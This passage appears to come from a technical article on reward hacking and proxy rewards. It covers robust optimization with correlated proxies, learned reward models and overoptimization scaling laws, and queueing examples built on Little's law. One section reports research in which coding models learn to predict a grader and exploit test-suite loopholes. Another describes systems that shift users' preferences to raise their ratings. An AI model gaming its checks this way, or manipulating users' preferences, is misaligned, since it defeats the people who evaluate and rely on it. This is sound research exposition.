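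These results are better than a designer could expect, because the table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. The choice matters a great deal. On the highway, a quarter of the best strength gave a median of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty.

Too strong a penalty can also fail, which the theory does not predict. The largest λ tested equaled σ̃. Since the proxy gain never exceeds √χ², no policy can then score higher than the base policy on the penalized objective, and an exact learner would lose no true reward. In the insulin task, however, the median true reward at this strength was −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. This is probably because ORPO only approximates the objective, through estimated visit counts and imperfect learning.

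### Training against the worst reward of a given correlation

ORPO maximizes a lower bound that is not the best possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy over the base policy's visits. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. For a policy that stays within what the base policy has done, the worst reward has a formula, and the gain under it is

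r · g̃ − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g̃²).

They derive this with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter way is to split the true reward instead of the proxy, as Z = rZ̃ + V, where V is uncorrelated with the proxy over the base policy's visits and has variance 1 − r². The part of the change in visits that is proportional to Z̃ accounts for g̃² of the χ² and cannot affect the average of V, so we only need to apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the remaining χ² − g̃².

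For r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the new bound raises the guaranteed gain from 0.63 to 0.90 at χ² = 1, but only from −0.34 to −0.33 at χ² = 9. Both bounds are positive exactly when g̃ > √((1 − r²)χ²), so the new bound guarantees larger improvements but does not certify any additional policies.

The worst-case reward may be one that no designer would intend, and guarding against it can make a policy too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, with no weight below zero. On the highway, the features might be commute time, acceleration and the distance between cars. The designer can also use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy neglects.

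They compared both versions with ORPO on the same five tasks, but used the version with features only where the rewards had several natural features. They also found that the original ORPO trained its discriminator too little in each round, so some policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never visits. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case results.

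Both new methods did better than ORPO under the worst reward, which is unsurprising because they train for exactly that measure. Their true reward was competitive with ORPO's. The worst-reward results leave out some of the most dangerous behaviour, because Liu and colleagues excluded any run in which the policy reached a state and action that the base policy never visits. They reported the frequency of such visits separately.

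A broader test used the highway and the epidemic. For each of several correlations, the test used 1,000 sets of feature weights that had that correlation with the proxy, and calculated each policy's average reward. The general version had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The methods differed less at low correlations, because the proxy carried little information.

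The version with features did best at some correlations, such as 0.3 on the highway. But when the worst reward could depend on features that were missing during training, that version's advantage shrank, while the general version's performance fell only a little. Restricting the possible rewards therefore makes sense only if the designer is confident that the list of features is complete.

### Known correlation, sound base policy, unchanged environment

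All these guarantees depend on r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward for at least a sample of states. Suppose a designer believes that r is 0.9 and trains a policy with a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 4. Liu and colleagues' formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.14. If r is really 0.5, the true reward may fall by as much as one standard deviation.

A sample can easily make r look too high. In the ramp example, 1,000 steps of ordinary driving have a 90 percent chance of not including the bad state. If they don't include it, the measured correlation is exactly 1 and the penalty is zero. For a reward fitted to data, a mean squared error of at most a tenth of the true reward's variance implies that r is at least 0.9, but only for the behaviour on which the error was measured.

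Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing r. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for the highway and 0.9 for insulin. This method avoids using the true reward, but it does not show that the correlation between the proxy and the true reward equals the chosen r.

The base policy has to be good because every guarantee is relative to it. If its true return is 0.2 standard deviations below the best possible, a new policy with a guaranteed gain of 0.1 is at most 0.1 below the best. A guaranteed improvement on a terrible policy may still be terrible. The base policy must also have tried the better options. In the two-state clinic, a manager who has always used one doctor has no record of visits with two doctors, so χ² is infinite for any policy that calls in the second doctor, and the bound gives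 no guarantee for that policy.

Finally, the correlation r and the base policy's visit counts are specific to one environment. If traffic grows until cars stand still on the ramp in one step out of 100 instead of one in 10,000, r drops from 0.99955 to 0.956, although neither reward has changed. A penalty set for the old r is then about a tenth of the size needed.

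## Why a learned reward can score well and still mislead

Queue length and average speed are formulas that an engineer wrote down and can check. The reward for a chatbot is usually a neural network that developers fit to examples of what people liked. They judge it mainly by testing it on more examples, but a reward that scores almost perfectly on those can still lead an optimizer to one of the worst available actions.

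### How developers fit a reward

The simplest data for learning a reward are logged outcomes. A clinic might record what the staff did at each visit and how the patient rated it, then fit the function that predicts ratings from staff actions with the smallest average squared error.

For chatbots, developers more often collect comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The learned reward r gives each answer a number, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

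P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that people pick A is 73 percent, and if it scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained network can score any answer, including answers unlike those people compared.

A learned reward agrees with what people want on the data it was fitted to, but whether it agrees elsewhere depends on how well the network extrapolates. No identity guarantees that agreement in the way Little's law connects the head count to waiting times under every policy, including untried ones.

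A learned reward can fit the comparison data perfectly and still have large errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Suppose that, for some dangerous request, a helpful answer is truly worth 2 and a refusal 3. A learned reward that is 1 too high for every helpful answer and 1 too low for every refusal scores them 3 and 2, which reverses their order. It still predicts every recorded choice as well as the true reward does, because errors that are the same for every answer in a group cancel when two of those answers are compared, however large the errors are.

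Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that developers should record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In this example, comparing some helpful answers with refusals would be enough, since the Bradley–Terry model could then estimate the difference between the groups.

### One bad action in a thousand

Suppose a program chooses among 1,000 actions. One hundred are truly worth 1 and 899 are worth 0, and the learned reward is correct for all of these. The last action is also worth 0, but its learned reward is 2. If the data contain every action equally often, the average error is only 2/1,000 = 0.002. An optimizer still picks the last action, because it has the highest learned reward, and gets 0 instead of 1.

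A low enough average error does rule this out. If every action makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is δ, no single error can exceed δ/p, since a larger one would push the average above δ by itself. The earlier bound for errors that are small everywhere then limits the loss from a single choice to 2δ/p. With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.0002, no learned value can be off by more than 0.2, so the loss is at most 0.4. Since every action here is worth either 0 or 1, the loss must be 0.

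The average error must be lower when the rarest action is rarer, so no fixed average error is safe for every data set. For any small δ, an action that is overvalued by 2 and makes up a share δ/2 of the data gives an average error of δ and causes the same failure. This matters for chatbots because they have so many possible answers. Even a 1,000-word vocabulary allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences, so at least one has a share of 10⁻³⁰ or less. No realistic test could show that the average error is small enough to rule out a large error on any answer.

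### Penalizing distance from the base model

Developers often limit the damage with a KL penalty. Training then maximizes the average learned reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the base model. The optimal policy multiplies the base model's probability of each action by e^(r/λ), where r is the action's learned reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The smaller λ is, the more strongly the policy favours actions with a high learned reward.

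The table applies this formula to the 1,000 actions, assuming the base model picks each equally often. The last column shows what the same training would achieve with the true values as the reward.

| Penalty λ | KL divergence | Average learned reward | Average true reward | True reward if trained on true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
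| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 4.17 | 1.56 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | 2.00 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

With a moderate penalty, optimizing the flawed reward raises the true reward from 0.10 to 0.62. But with λ = 0.1, the policy picks the bad action more than 99 percent of the time. The learned reward increases with every row of the table, so a developer who sees only the learned reward can't tell when to stop.

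The best λ in this example is about 0.3, but that value is not safe in general. Suppose the bad action comes up in only one draw in 5,000 and its learned value is 10. The average error is still 0.002. But at λ = 0.3, the policy multiplies that action's probability by about 300 trillion before rescaling, so it picks the action almost every time. A cap on the learned reward would also cap this multiplier. For any given λ, a low enough average error would then keep the loss small.

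### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model's answers against each smaller model.

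They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in true score was approximately

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Roughly, α measures how fast the true score rises at first, and β measures how soon errors in the learned reward outweigh that initial gain.

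For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25, at d = 2.5. The KL divergence there is d² = 6.25. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so this corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more makes the result worse, and at d = 5 the result is no better than a single random answer.

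Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave higher peak true scores. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the learned rewards were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. The penalty did not raise the true score attainable at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

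Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when success is measured by the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones. Removing the separate reward model therefore does not remove the problem.

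Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers that differ from those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. Ordinary random noise cannot explain the fall. If the learned reward is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then the true score rises on average half as fast as the learned reward and does not fall.

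### Rare but enormous errors

Errors that are independent of quality can still be harmful if some of them are enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size.

Suppose the base model has a 1/t² chance of giving an answer whose learned reward is too high by t or more. The chance of an error of at least 10,000 is then one in 100 million. Suppose also that a policy gives such answers 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. These errors average 20,000, so the policy's average learned reward is about 200 higher than the base model's, but the other 99 percent of its answers are no better. The policy is a million times as likely as the base model to give an answer with such a large error,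 but the KL divergence is only 0.13 because it depends on the logarithm of that factor. A policy can gain more reward at a lower KL divergence by picking even rarer answers with larger errors, so a stronger KL penalty does not solve the problem. The χ² divergence used by Laidlaw and colleagues would be about 10,000 for this policy.

When errors are normally distributed, gaining a unit of reward from larger errors requires more KL divergence. An error of at least ten standard deviations has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. A policy that gives answers with such errors 1 percent of the time gains only about 0.1 standard deviations in average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.48.

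Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed, the true reward can rise without limit as the penalty weakens. A post on the same work, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, specifies that the errors must also be independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues searched for the highest scores that existing reward models give and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, which suggests that enormous errors were not the main danger in those models. But if a reward model overvalues long answers and very long answers are bad, its errors are not independent of the true reward, which can then fall even though no error is enormous.

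### How fast the possible loss grows

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a limit on the loss for a given penalty λ. They compare a policy trained on the true reward r* with one trained on a learned reward r̃, both optimal for the same λ.

1. Training multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by a weight w, which is e^(r/λ) divided by its average under the base model.
2. The resulting gain in true reward is the covariance of r* and w over the base model's answers.
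3. Let w* be the weights from training on the true reward and w̃ those from the learned one. The loss from using the learned reward is then the covariance of r* with w* − w̃. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most σ, the standard deviation of r*, times the standard deviation of w* − w̃.
4. The standard deviation of w* − w̃ is at most W/λ times the root-mean-square error ε of the learned reward, where W is an upper limit on the weights.

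Therefore

loss ≤ (W/λ) · σ · ε.

If both rewards lie between −B and B, W is at most e^(2B/λ). As the penalty λ shrinks, the bound grows at least in proportion to 1/λ, and at first much faster because of the exponential. W stops growing only when it reaches 1 divided by the base model's probability of its least likely answer.

For the 1,000 actions, σ is 0.3 and ε is √(4/1,000) ≈ 0.063. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change any policy and makes B equal to 1. At λ = 1, the bound on the loss is 0.14, while the actual loss is about 0.001. At λ = 0.5, the bound is above 2, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 1.

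Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that this bound explains why aggressive training leads to reward hacking. Such training raises the upper limit on the loss, but the loss itself may not rise. If the truly best answer has the highest learned reward, the loss shrinks to zero as λ does, however wrong the other values are. The bound also assumes that training finds the best policy for each λ. In their tests on a safety task, the best possible gain in learned reward was 2.76 over the range of KL divergences they studied. Best-of-n sampling reached 2.72, but the two reinforcement learning methods reached only about 2.1.

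The same bound is an argument for reward ensembles, which average the scores of several learned rewards. If the errors of n rewards are independent and have mean zero for every answer, the root-mean-square error of the averaged score falls as 1/√n. Four rewards then halve the bound on the loss, and a hundred reduce it to a tenth.

For the 1,000 actions, an ensemble of five rewards works well if only one assigns the bad action a value of 2 and the others give it 0. The average is 0.4, so the optimizer chooses an action worth 1. But if all five make the same mistake, the average is still 2. This could easily happen when developers train all five on the same comparisons, since each network may learn to score longer answers higher. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose experiments they cite, found that ensembles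 reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

### Models that learn what a grader accepts

In these bounds, the reward's errors are fixed, and the optimizer finds them by trying many answers or shifting probabilities. A language model may also learn a general skill of predicting what a grader will accept. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for this skill in models trained to write programs. Their proxy reward was not learned but was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete suite with three known loopholes. A complete suite measured true success.

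Their main model, with 14 billion parameters, showed the familiar pattern. Its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86 percent, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near training step 100 and then fell to 12 percent. By the end, about 65 percent of its programs passed the incomplete tests but failed almost all of the complete ones.

During training, Beigi and colleagues repeatedly showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it and why the two might differ. Two other language models scored the replies. The model began to judge correctness well around step 27, to predict the grader's verdict around step 47 and to explain the loopholes around step 103. It began to exploit them often only around step 164.

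The replies also helped predict later exploitation. Beigi and colleagues looked at saved versions of the model that exploited loopholes in fewer than 5 percent of their programs. Twenty steps later, the rate was 37 percent for versions with high scores on all three questions and 5 percent for those with low scores.

They then copied the model at about step 180 and continued training the copies with different graders. When they closed two of the loopholes, the model switched to the third, which then accounted for 85 to 91 percent of all exploits. Rewarding it with the complete tests cut exploitation from 40 to 3 percent, but its replies about the loopholes hardly changed. After 80 steps they brought back the original grader, and exploitation returned to 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

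In another test, Beigi and colleagues removed the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities. Exploitation fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding tasks without a grader dropped only from 61 to 59 percent. But they do not consider this a clean remedy, because the model also wrote more programs that failed even the incomplete tests.

All of this evidence comes from programming tasks with loopholes that the researchers knew about. It still suggests a problem for developers who fix errors one at a time. Before training, a loophole may affect so few programs that it hardly changes the average error, but it can become the main source of reward once developers close the others.

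### When a learned reward is still worth using

Gao and colleagues point out that developers use learned rewards for tasks that are hard to judge automatically, such as summarizing a text, answering questions and general assistance. Developers have no formula for a good summary that they could use instead. The curves Gao and colleagues report also rise before they fall, so optimizing a learned reward a little can help a great deal even if optimizing it fully would be harmful.

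Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true values of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they carry no information about the rest. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the data limit the possible gain to roughly σ√(2 log M). A KL divergence of at most K separately limits it to σ√(2K). The attainable gain therefore grows as

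√min(log M, K).

Raising the KL divergence K far above log M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization, so doubling M justifies raising K by only about 0.7.

(Monteiro Paes and colleagues claim to disprove the idea that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Their own formula for the gain is λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For normally distributed rewards, this equals σ√(2K), so the two papers agree in that case.)

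Aouad and colleagues tested how the true reward depends on the amount of data, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each could produce. For the smallest model, trained on noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, so the results hardly distinguish between the two. They clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which explained only 57 and 80 percent. Increasing the data 500-fold, from the smallest set to the largest, raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

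Their proof also describes a learned reward that assigns each answer its expected true value given the comparisons. For any policy based only on those comparisons, the average learned reward equals the average true reward, so raising one raises the other. This is the closest a learned reward comes to an identity like Little's law. But the expected values are correct only if the developer has the right statistical model of how true values vary and how people choose, and ordinary reward training does not guarantee that.

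A more practical option is to be pessimistic about answers that the data barely cover. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showing that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a cautious estimate succeeds, provided the data cover enough of the relevant answers. If the clinic's program subtracted a large enough margin for uncertainty from the learned value of every rarely tried action, it would avoid an action that looks excellent based on very few records.

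Developers can also collect new comparisons during training. Once the optimizer starts picking the bad action out of 1,000, that action appears often in the new data, and people's judgments quickly reveal the error. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Under these assumptions, splitting training into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, raises the final true score by βd log k. With β = 0.2, d = 5 and four rounds, the gain is about 1.4. They did not test the formula, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

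## What breaks when the environment changes

New comparisons can correct a learned reward as the optimizer's behaviour changes, but the environment also changes, as when traffic grows, a neighbouring clinic closes, or people come to want different things. These changes cause different kinds of failure, though engineers often treat them as one problem and respond by retraining. Retraining helps if a policy is out of date. It doesn't help a manager who misjudges the wait from a correct head count, and it can make matters worse if the reward or the planning model no longer fits the world.

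### Reading the wait from a changing queue

Dividing the head count by the arrival rate gives the average stay if conditions have been steady for a while. When arrivals are rising, some of the people now in the room came when the rate was lower, so the current rate is the wrong one to divide by. The time-varying Little's law takes the earlier rates into account:

L(t) = ∫₀^∞ λ(t − s) · P(someone who arrived at time t − s stays longer than s) ds

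Here L(t) is the expected number present at time t, λ(t − s) is the arrival rate s hours earlier, and the probability is the share of those arrivals who have not yet left. If the arrival rate and the distribution of stays never change, λ moves outside the integral. The remaining integral equals the average stay, W, so the formula becomes L = λW.

Suppose every patient stays exactly 1 hour, and arrivals have risen by 4 an hour each hour to 10 an hour now. Everyone who came in the last hour is still present and everyone else has left, so

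L = ∫₀¹ (10 − 4s) ds = 10 − 2 = 8.

A manager who divides the count of 8 by the current arrival rate of 10 an hour gets 0.8 hours, which is 12 minutes too short. The count matches the arrival rate of half an hour ago, which was 8 an hour. *Time-Varying Queues* (Whitt, 2018) calls this a time lag. If the length of stay, W, varies, the lag is about E(W²)/(2E(W)), so a few very long stays can make it much longer.

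Kim and Whitt use the time-varying law to correct the estimate. They fit a straight line or a quadratic curve to the arrival data, then solve for the average stay that would produce the observed count. With a straight line this means solving a quadratic equation, which in the example is

8 = 10W − 2W².

The equation's solutions are 1 hour and 4 hours. The second is impossible, because the line would put the arrival rate 4 hours ago at −6 an hour, so the average stay is 1 hour. Kim and Whitt tested their method on simulated queues with many servers and on data from a call centre, and found that it effectively estimated and reduced the bias.

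A manager can tell from the arrival log alone whether she needs the correction. When arrivals change steadily and all stays are equal, the relative error is half the change in the arrival rate during one stay, divided by the current rate. That is 2/10, or 20 percent, for a stay of 1 hour, but only 2 percent for a stay of 6 minutes. *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law* suggests dividing a long record into batches to calculate confidence intervals. A steady rise or fall from batch to batch would also be a sign that conditions are changing.

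The correction assumes that the distribution of stays does not change when arrivals do, which Kim and Whitt say can happen if staffing follows demand. If staffing does not follow demand, the error can change direction. Suppose the clinic can treat 10 patients an hour, and arrivals are 14 an hour from 9:00 to 11:00 and 6 an hour before and after. If patients arrive in a smooth flow, the queue grows to 8 by 11:00 and disappears at 13:00.

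| Time | Patients waiting | Arrivals per hour | Queue divided by arrival rate | Actual wait of a new arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 11:00 | 8 | 14 | 34 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Noon | 4 | 6 | 40 minutes | 24 minutes |

The estimate rises while the real wait halves. Dividing the queue by the treatment rate of 10 gives the right answer at both times, but the manager then has to know how many doctors will be working while the patient waits. She could also adjust the number of doctors to keep waits stable. *Real Time Estimations for the Waiting Time Distribution in Time Varying Queues* (2020) cites work showing that a staffing method called the modified-offered-load approximation stabilizes the mean wait, among other measures. The method estimates how many servers would be busy if there were no limit on their number, and bases staffing on that estimate. The drawback is that the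 number of doctors on duty has to change through the day.

Many systems follow a daily or weekly pattern, and Whitt describes a periodic version of the law for them. He and Zhang developed it after studying an Israeli emergency department. It relates the average number present in a given hour of the week, such as 3 to 4 p.m. on Mondays, to average arrivals in the hours before. These averages require many weeks of data, and the pattern must not change during that time.

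A learning program is unaffected if its reward adds up the head count over a whole day that starts and ends with an empty room, because the finite-window identity is exact however arrivals vary. But a program or manager that compares policies by the count at a single moment can rank them wrongly. In the first example, suppose another policy makes half the patients stay 30 minutes and the other half 96. The average stay rises from 60 to 63 minutes, yet the count falls from 8 to about 7.7, because most of the longer stays began when fewer patients were arriving. Adding up the count until everyone has left removes the error, but the comparison then has to wait until the end of the day.

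### A correct reward and an outdated policy

Even when the queue measures waiting perfectly, a policy learned under old conditions may perform badly under new ones. Suppose a junction lets through 30 cars a minute in whichever direction has a green light, and yellow time is negligible. A controller has learned to give the main road two thirds of the time and the side road one third. The main road can then handle 20 cars a minute and the side road 10, which is enough for the 15 and 8 that arrive. If side-road traffic rises to 12 a minute, the queue there grows by 2 cars a minute, although the main road still has room for 5 more. Giving the main road 17/30 of the time and the side road 13/30 would serve both. The reward correctly penalizes the growing queue, but a controller that has stopped learning cannot change its policy in response.

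Zheng and colleagues saw this happen at a junction in one of the Chinese cities they studied. They trained their queue-length controller on one day of traffic and tested two copies on the next day, only one of which kept learning. Traffic volumes were very similar on the two days until about 19:00, and both copies did well. Then traffic rose suddenly, which had not happened on the first day. The copy that had stopped learning ended in a traffic jam, while the other kept travel times fairly low. This was one evening at one junction, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

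Continuing to learn has its own problems. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) studies them in a simulated web service. A dispatcher sends each request to the server with the shortest queue. One request in ten takes ten times as long as normal, for example because of a hardware fault. If a request exceeds a time limit, the dispatcher can send a copy to a second server and use whichever finishes first. A shorter limit speeds up more slow requests but gives the servers more work. Every half second, a learning program chooses one of six time limits, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or turns copying off.

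The program's reward is minus the 95th percentile of response times in each half-second window. Little's law does not cover percentiles, and a day's 95th percentile is not the average of its windows' 95th percentiles. The experiments therefore test how to keep learning as the environment changes, not whether a proxy is equivalent to its objective.

The best time limit depends on how many requests arrive and how long they take. To learn a new limit, the program has to explore, trying good and bad actions alike. A program that explored only once, at the start, failed to handle later workloads. Exploring again for each new workload worked, but response times got worse each time until the program had learned. Because they could grow without bound, Hamadanian and colleagues added a safeguard that stops all copying when any server's queue exceeds 50 requests and returns control to the program when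 every queue is below 3.

A neural network that trains on one workload for a long time also loses what it learned about earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Hamadanian and colleagues solved this by training a separate policy for each workload and switching between them. A simple classifier recognized the workload from the arrival rate and sizes of the requests, and results did not suffer even when the classifier was wrong 10 percent of the time. When workloads changed slowly, separate policies did much better than a single policy, even one that could observe the same two features. When workloads changed a thousand times faster, a single policy that could observe those features did just as well, because its recent experience always included every workload.

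Another common approach is to store old experience and keep training on it. Hamadanian and colleagues tried four ways of choosing what to store:

- A small store lost the older workloads.
- A large store had too few examples of a workload that appeared late.
- Combining a large and a small store worked well for a late workload but not for remembering one that had been absent for a long time.
- A separate store for each workload remembered the absent one but did less well on the late one.

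No choice worked in every case, so a designer would need to know in advance how the workload was going to change.

They then used recorded request rates from a large web company, which changed less neatly. When the rates changed slowly over the day, their full system's response times were 22 percent better on average than those of a single policy that observed the workload. The single policy had explored at medium arrival rates and later made only small adjustments, so it did worst when rates were low or high. On a record with sudden rushes, the single policy did well in the rushes but badly in quiet periods, because its rewards were thousands of times larger in the rushes and errors there dominated its training. A queue-length reward could cause the same problem, since a jam produces far larger penalties than normal traffic.

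A general-purpose change detector did poorly on both records. It learns to predict what the system will do next and reports a change when its predictions keep failing, but real systems vary so much from moment to moment that failed predictions are normal. With its default settings, the detector created hundreds of policies, and even after tuning it did no better than the single policy. Hamadanian and colleagues conclude that designers should use their knowledge of the system to choose what to monitor.

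A detector can easily flag ordinary variation as change. In Whitt's data from an American bank's call centre, the number of calls around 1 p.m. on 25 successive Mondays averaged 2,842, with a variance of 24,500. If calls were a Poisson process with the same rate every Monday, the variance would also be 2,842. Under that assumption, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off when the count was more than 160 calls from the mean. The real standard deviation is 157, so the alarm would go off on about three Mondays in ten without any lasting change.

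A rising queue doesn't prove that the policy is out of date either, since even the best policy may have longer queues when traffic is heavy. The engineer has to compare the policy with an alternative under the same traffic, for instance by running a fixed-time plan in a simulator. Once she knows that the policy is out of date, repairing it involves some bad decisions on a live system, storing old policies or data, and designing a safeguard. A later method, LCPO, aims to reduce these burdens. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (2023) calls it a simple approach and reports that it outperformed leading alternatives in several environments with real and artificial changes.

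### A learned relation that drifts

With a learned reward, an up-to-date policy may be optimizing the wrong quantity. Suppose staff at a service desk time some customers while 10 arrive per minute, and fit the rule

wait in minutes = queue / 10.

By Little's law, dividing the average queue length by 10 gives exactly the average wait in minutes when arrivals average 10 a minute. People using this rule may not know that the 10 is the arrival rate. If arrivals later fall to 5 a minute, an average queue of 20 means an average wait of 4 minutes, but the rule still gives 2.

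The rule still ranks policies correctly if they all face the new arrival rate, because it predicts half the true wait for each. It can rank them wrongly if they ran on days with different arrival rates. If one policy has a queue of 30 on a busy day and another has a queue of 20 on a quiet day, the true waits are 3 and 4 minutes, but the rule predicts 3 and 2. The manager will also make mistakes if she weighs waiting against something else. For example, if she opens another desk only when the predicted wait exceeds 3 minutes, she will leave it closed on a quiet day when customers are waiting 4 minutes.

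The learned rewards described earlier had errors from the start, in cases the data barely covered. This rule had no error when the staff fitted it, so testing it on more cases from the same month would not have revealed the problem. The staff can detect it only by timing some new customers and comparing their waits with the rule's predictions.

If they know the cause, they can easily fix the problem by measuring the arrival rate and dividing by that instead of 10. For a large neural network trained on human ratings, nobody has a list of the conditions its predictions depend on, so developers usually have to refit it to recent data and decide how far back that data should go.

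A simple model shows the tradeoff. Suppose each new measurement has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the true value drifts by d from one measurement to the next. The average of the last n measurements has a random error of σ/√n, and it lags behind the current value by about dn/2. The mean squared error is therefore

σ²/n + d²n²/4,

which is lowest at n = (2σ²/d²)^(1/3). With σ = 2 minutes and d = 0.01 minutes, the best choice is to use the last 43 measurements, and the typical error is 0.37 minutes. If the drift is ten times as fast, the best choice is the last 9, and the typical error is about 0.8 minutes. Collecting measurements more often helps because the value then drifts less between them, but someone has to pay for each one.

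A relation may also change because somebody acts on it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions the best-known version of this problem, the Lucas critique in economics. In 1976, Robert Lucas warned that policy rules based on an estimated model of the economy can fail because people adapt to the policy. If the service desk published its predicted waits, customers might come when the predicted wait was short, and the arrival rate would then depend on the rule. The staff cannot learn from past data how customers will respond to the rule before it is published. They could try it at one desk first, but that would delay its use elsewhere.

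### When people's preferences change

So far, the true objective has stayed the same, since patients wanted short waits before and after every change. But a reward fitted to people's ratings can go out of date when what they want changes, and a system that interacts with them every day may cause that change.

Suppose a news app can show long or short articles. At first its readers value a long article at 5 and a short one at 4. After a month of only short articles, they value short ones at 7 and long ones at 2, while a month of only long articles leaves their values unchanged. By the readers' original values, the app should show long articles. But if it collects ratings at the end of the month, it will get 7 for short articles if it showed only those, and 5 for long articles if it showed only those. An app that maximizes these ratings would therefore show short articles and change its readers'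 tastes. Even perfectly accurate measurements can't determine which values the app should serve, because the readers' values depend on what it shows them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process by letting the reward function change over time, partly in response to the system's actions. They argue that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways those people would not want. They compare eight definitions of what the system should optimize and find that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

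The app's developers cannot detect this kind of influence from new ratings alone, because the system has already influenced the people who give them. They could keep a random group of readers on the old mix of articles and compare the two groups' preferences over time. A change in only one group would suggest that the app caused it, while a change in both would suggest an outside cause. During the comparison, the control group would miss any improvement the new system brings. Even after measuring the influence, the developers would still have to decide whether the readers' original or later values should count.

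### Planning with a wrong model

Some programs calculate which policy to use instead of finding it by trial and error. They use a transition model, often learned from data, to predict each policy's return, then pick the policy with the highest prediction. Even if the reward is exactly right, the choice can be wrong if the model is inaccurate or out of date. In the two-state clinic, a plan based on the old chance of clearing a crowded room in an hour called for two doctors, but one doctor was better after the neighbouring practice closed.

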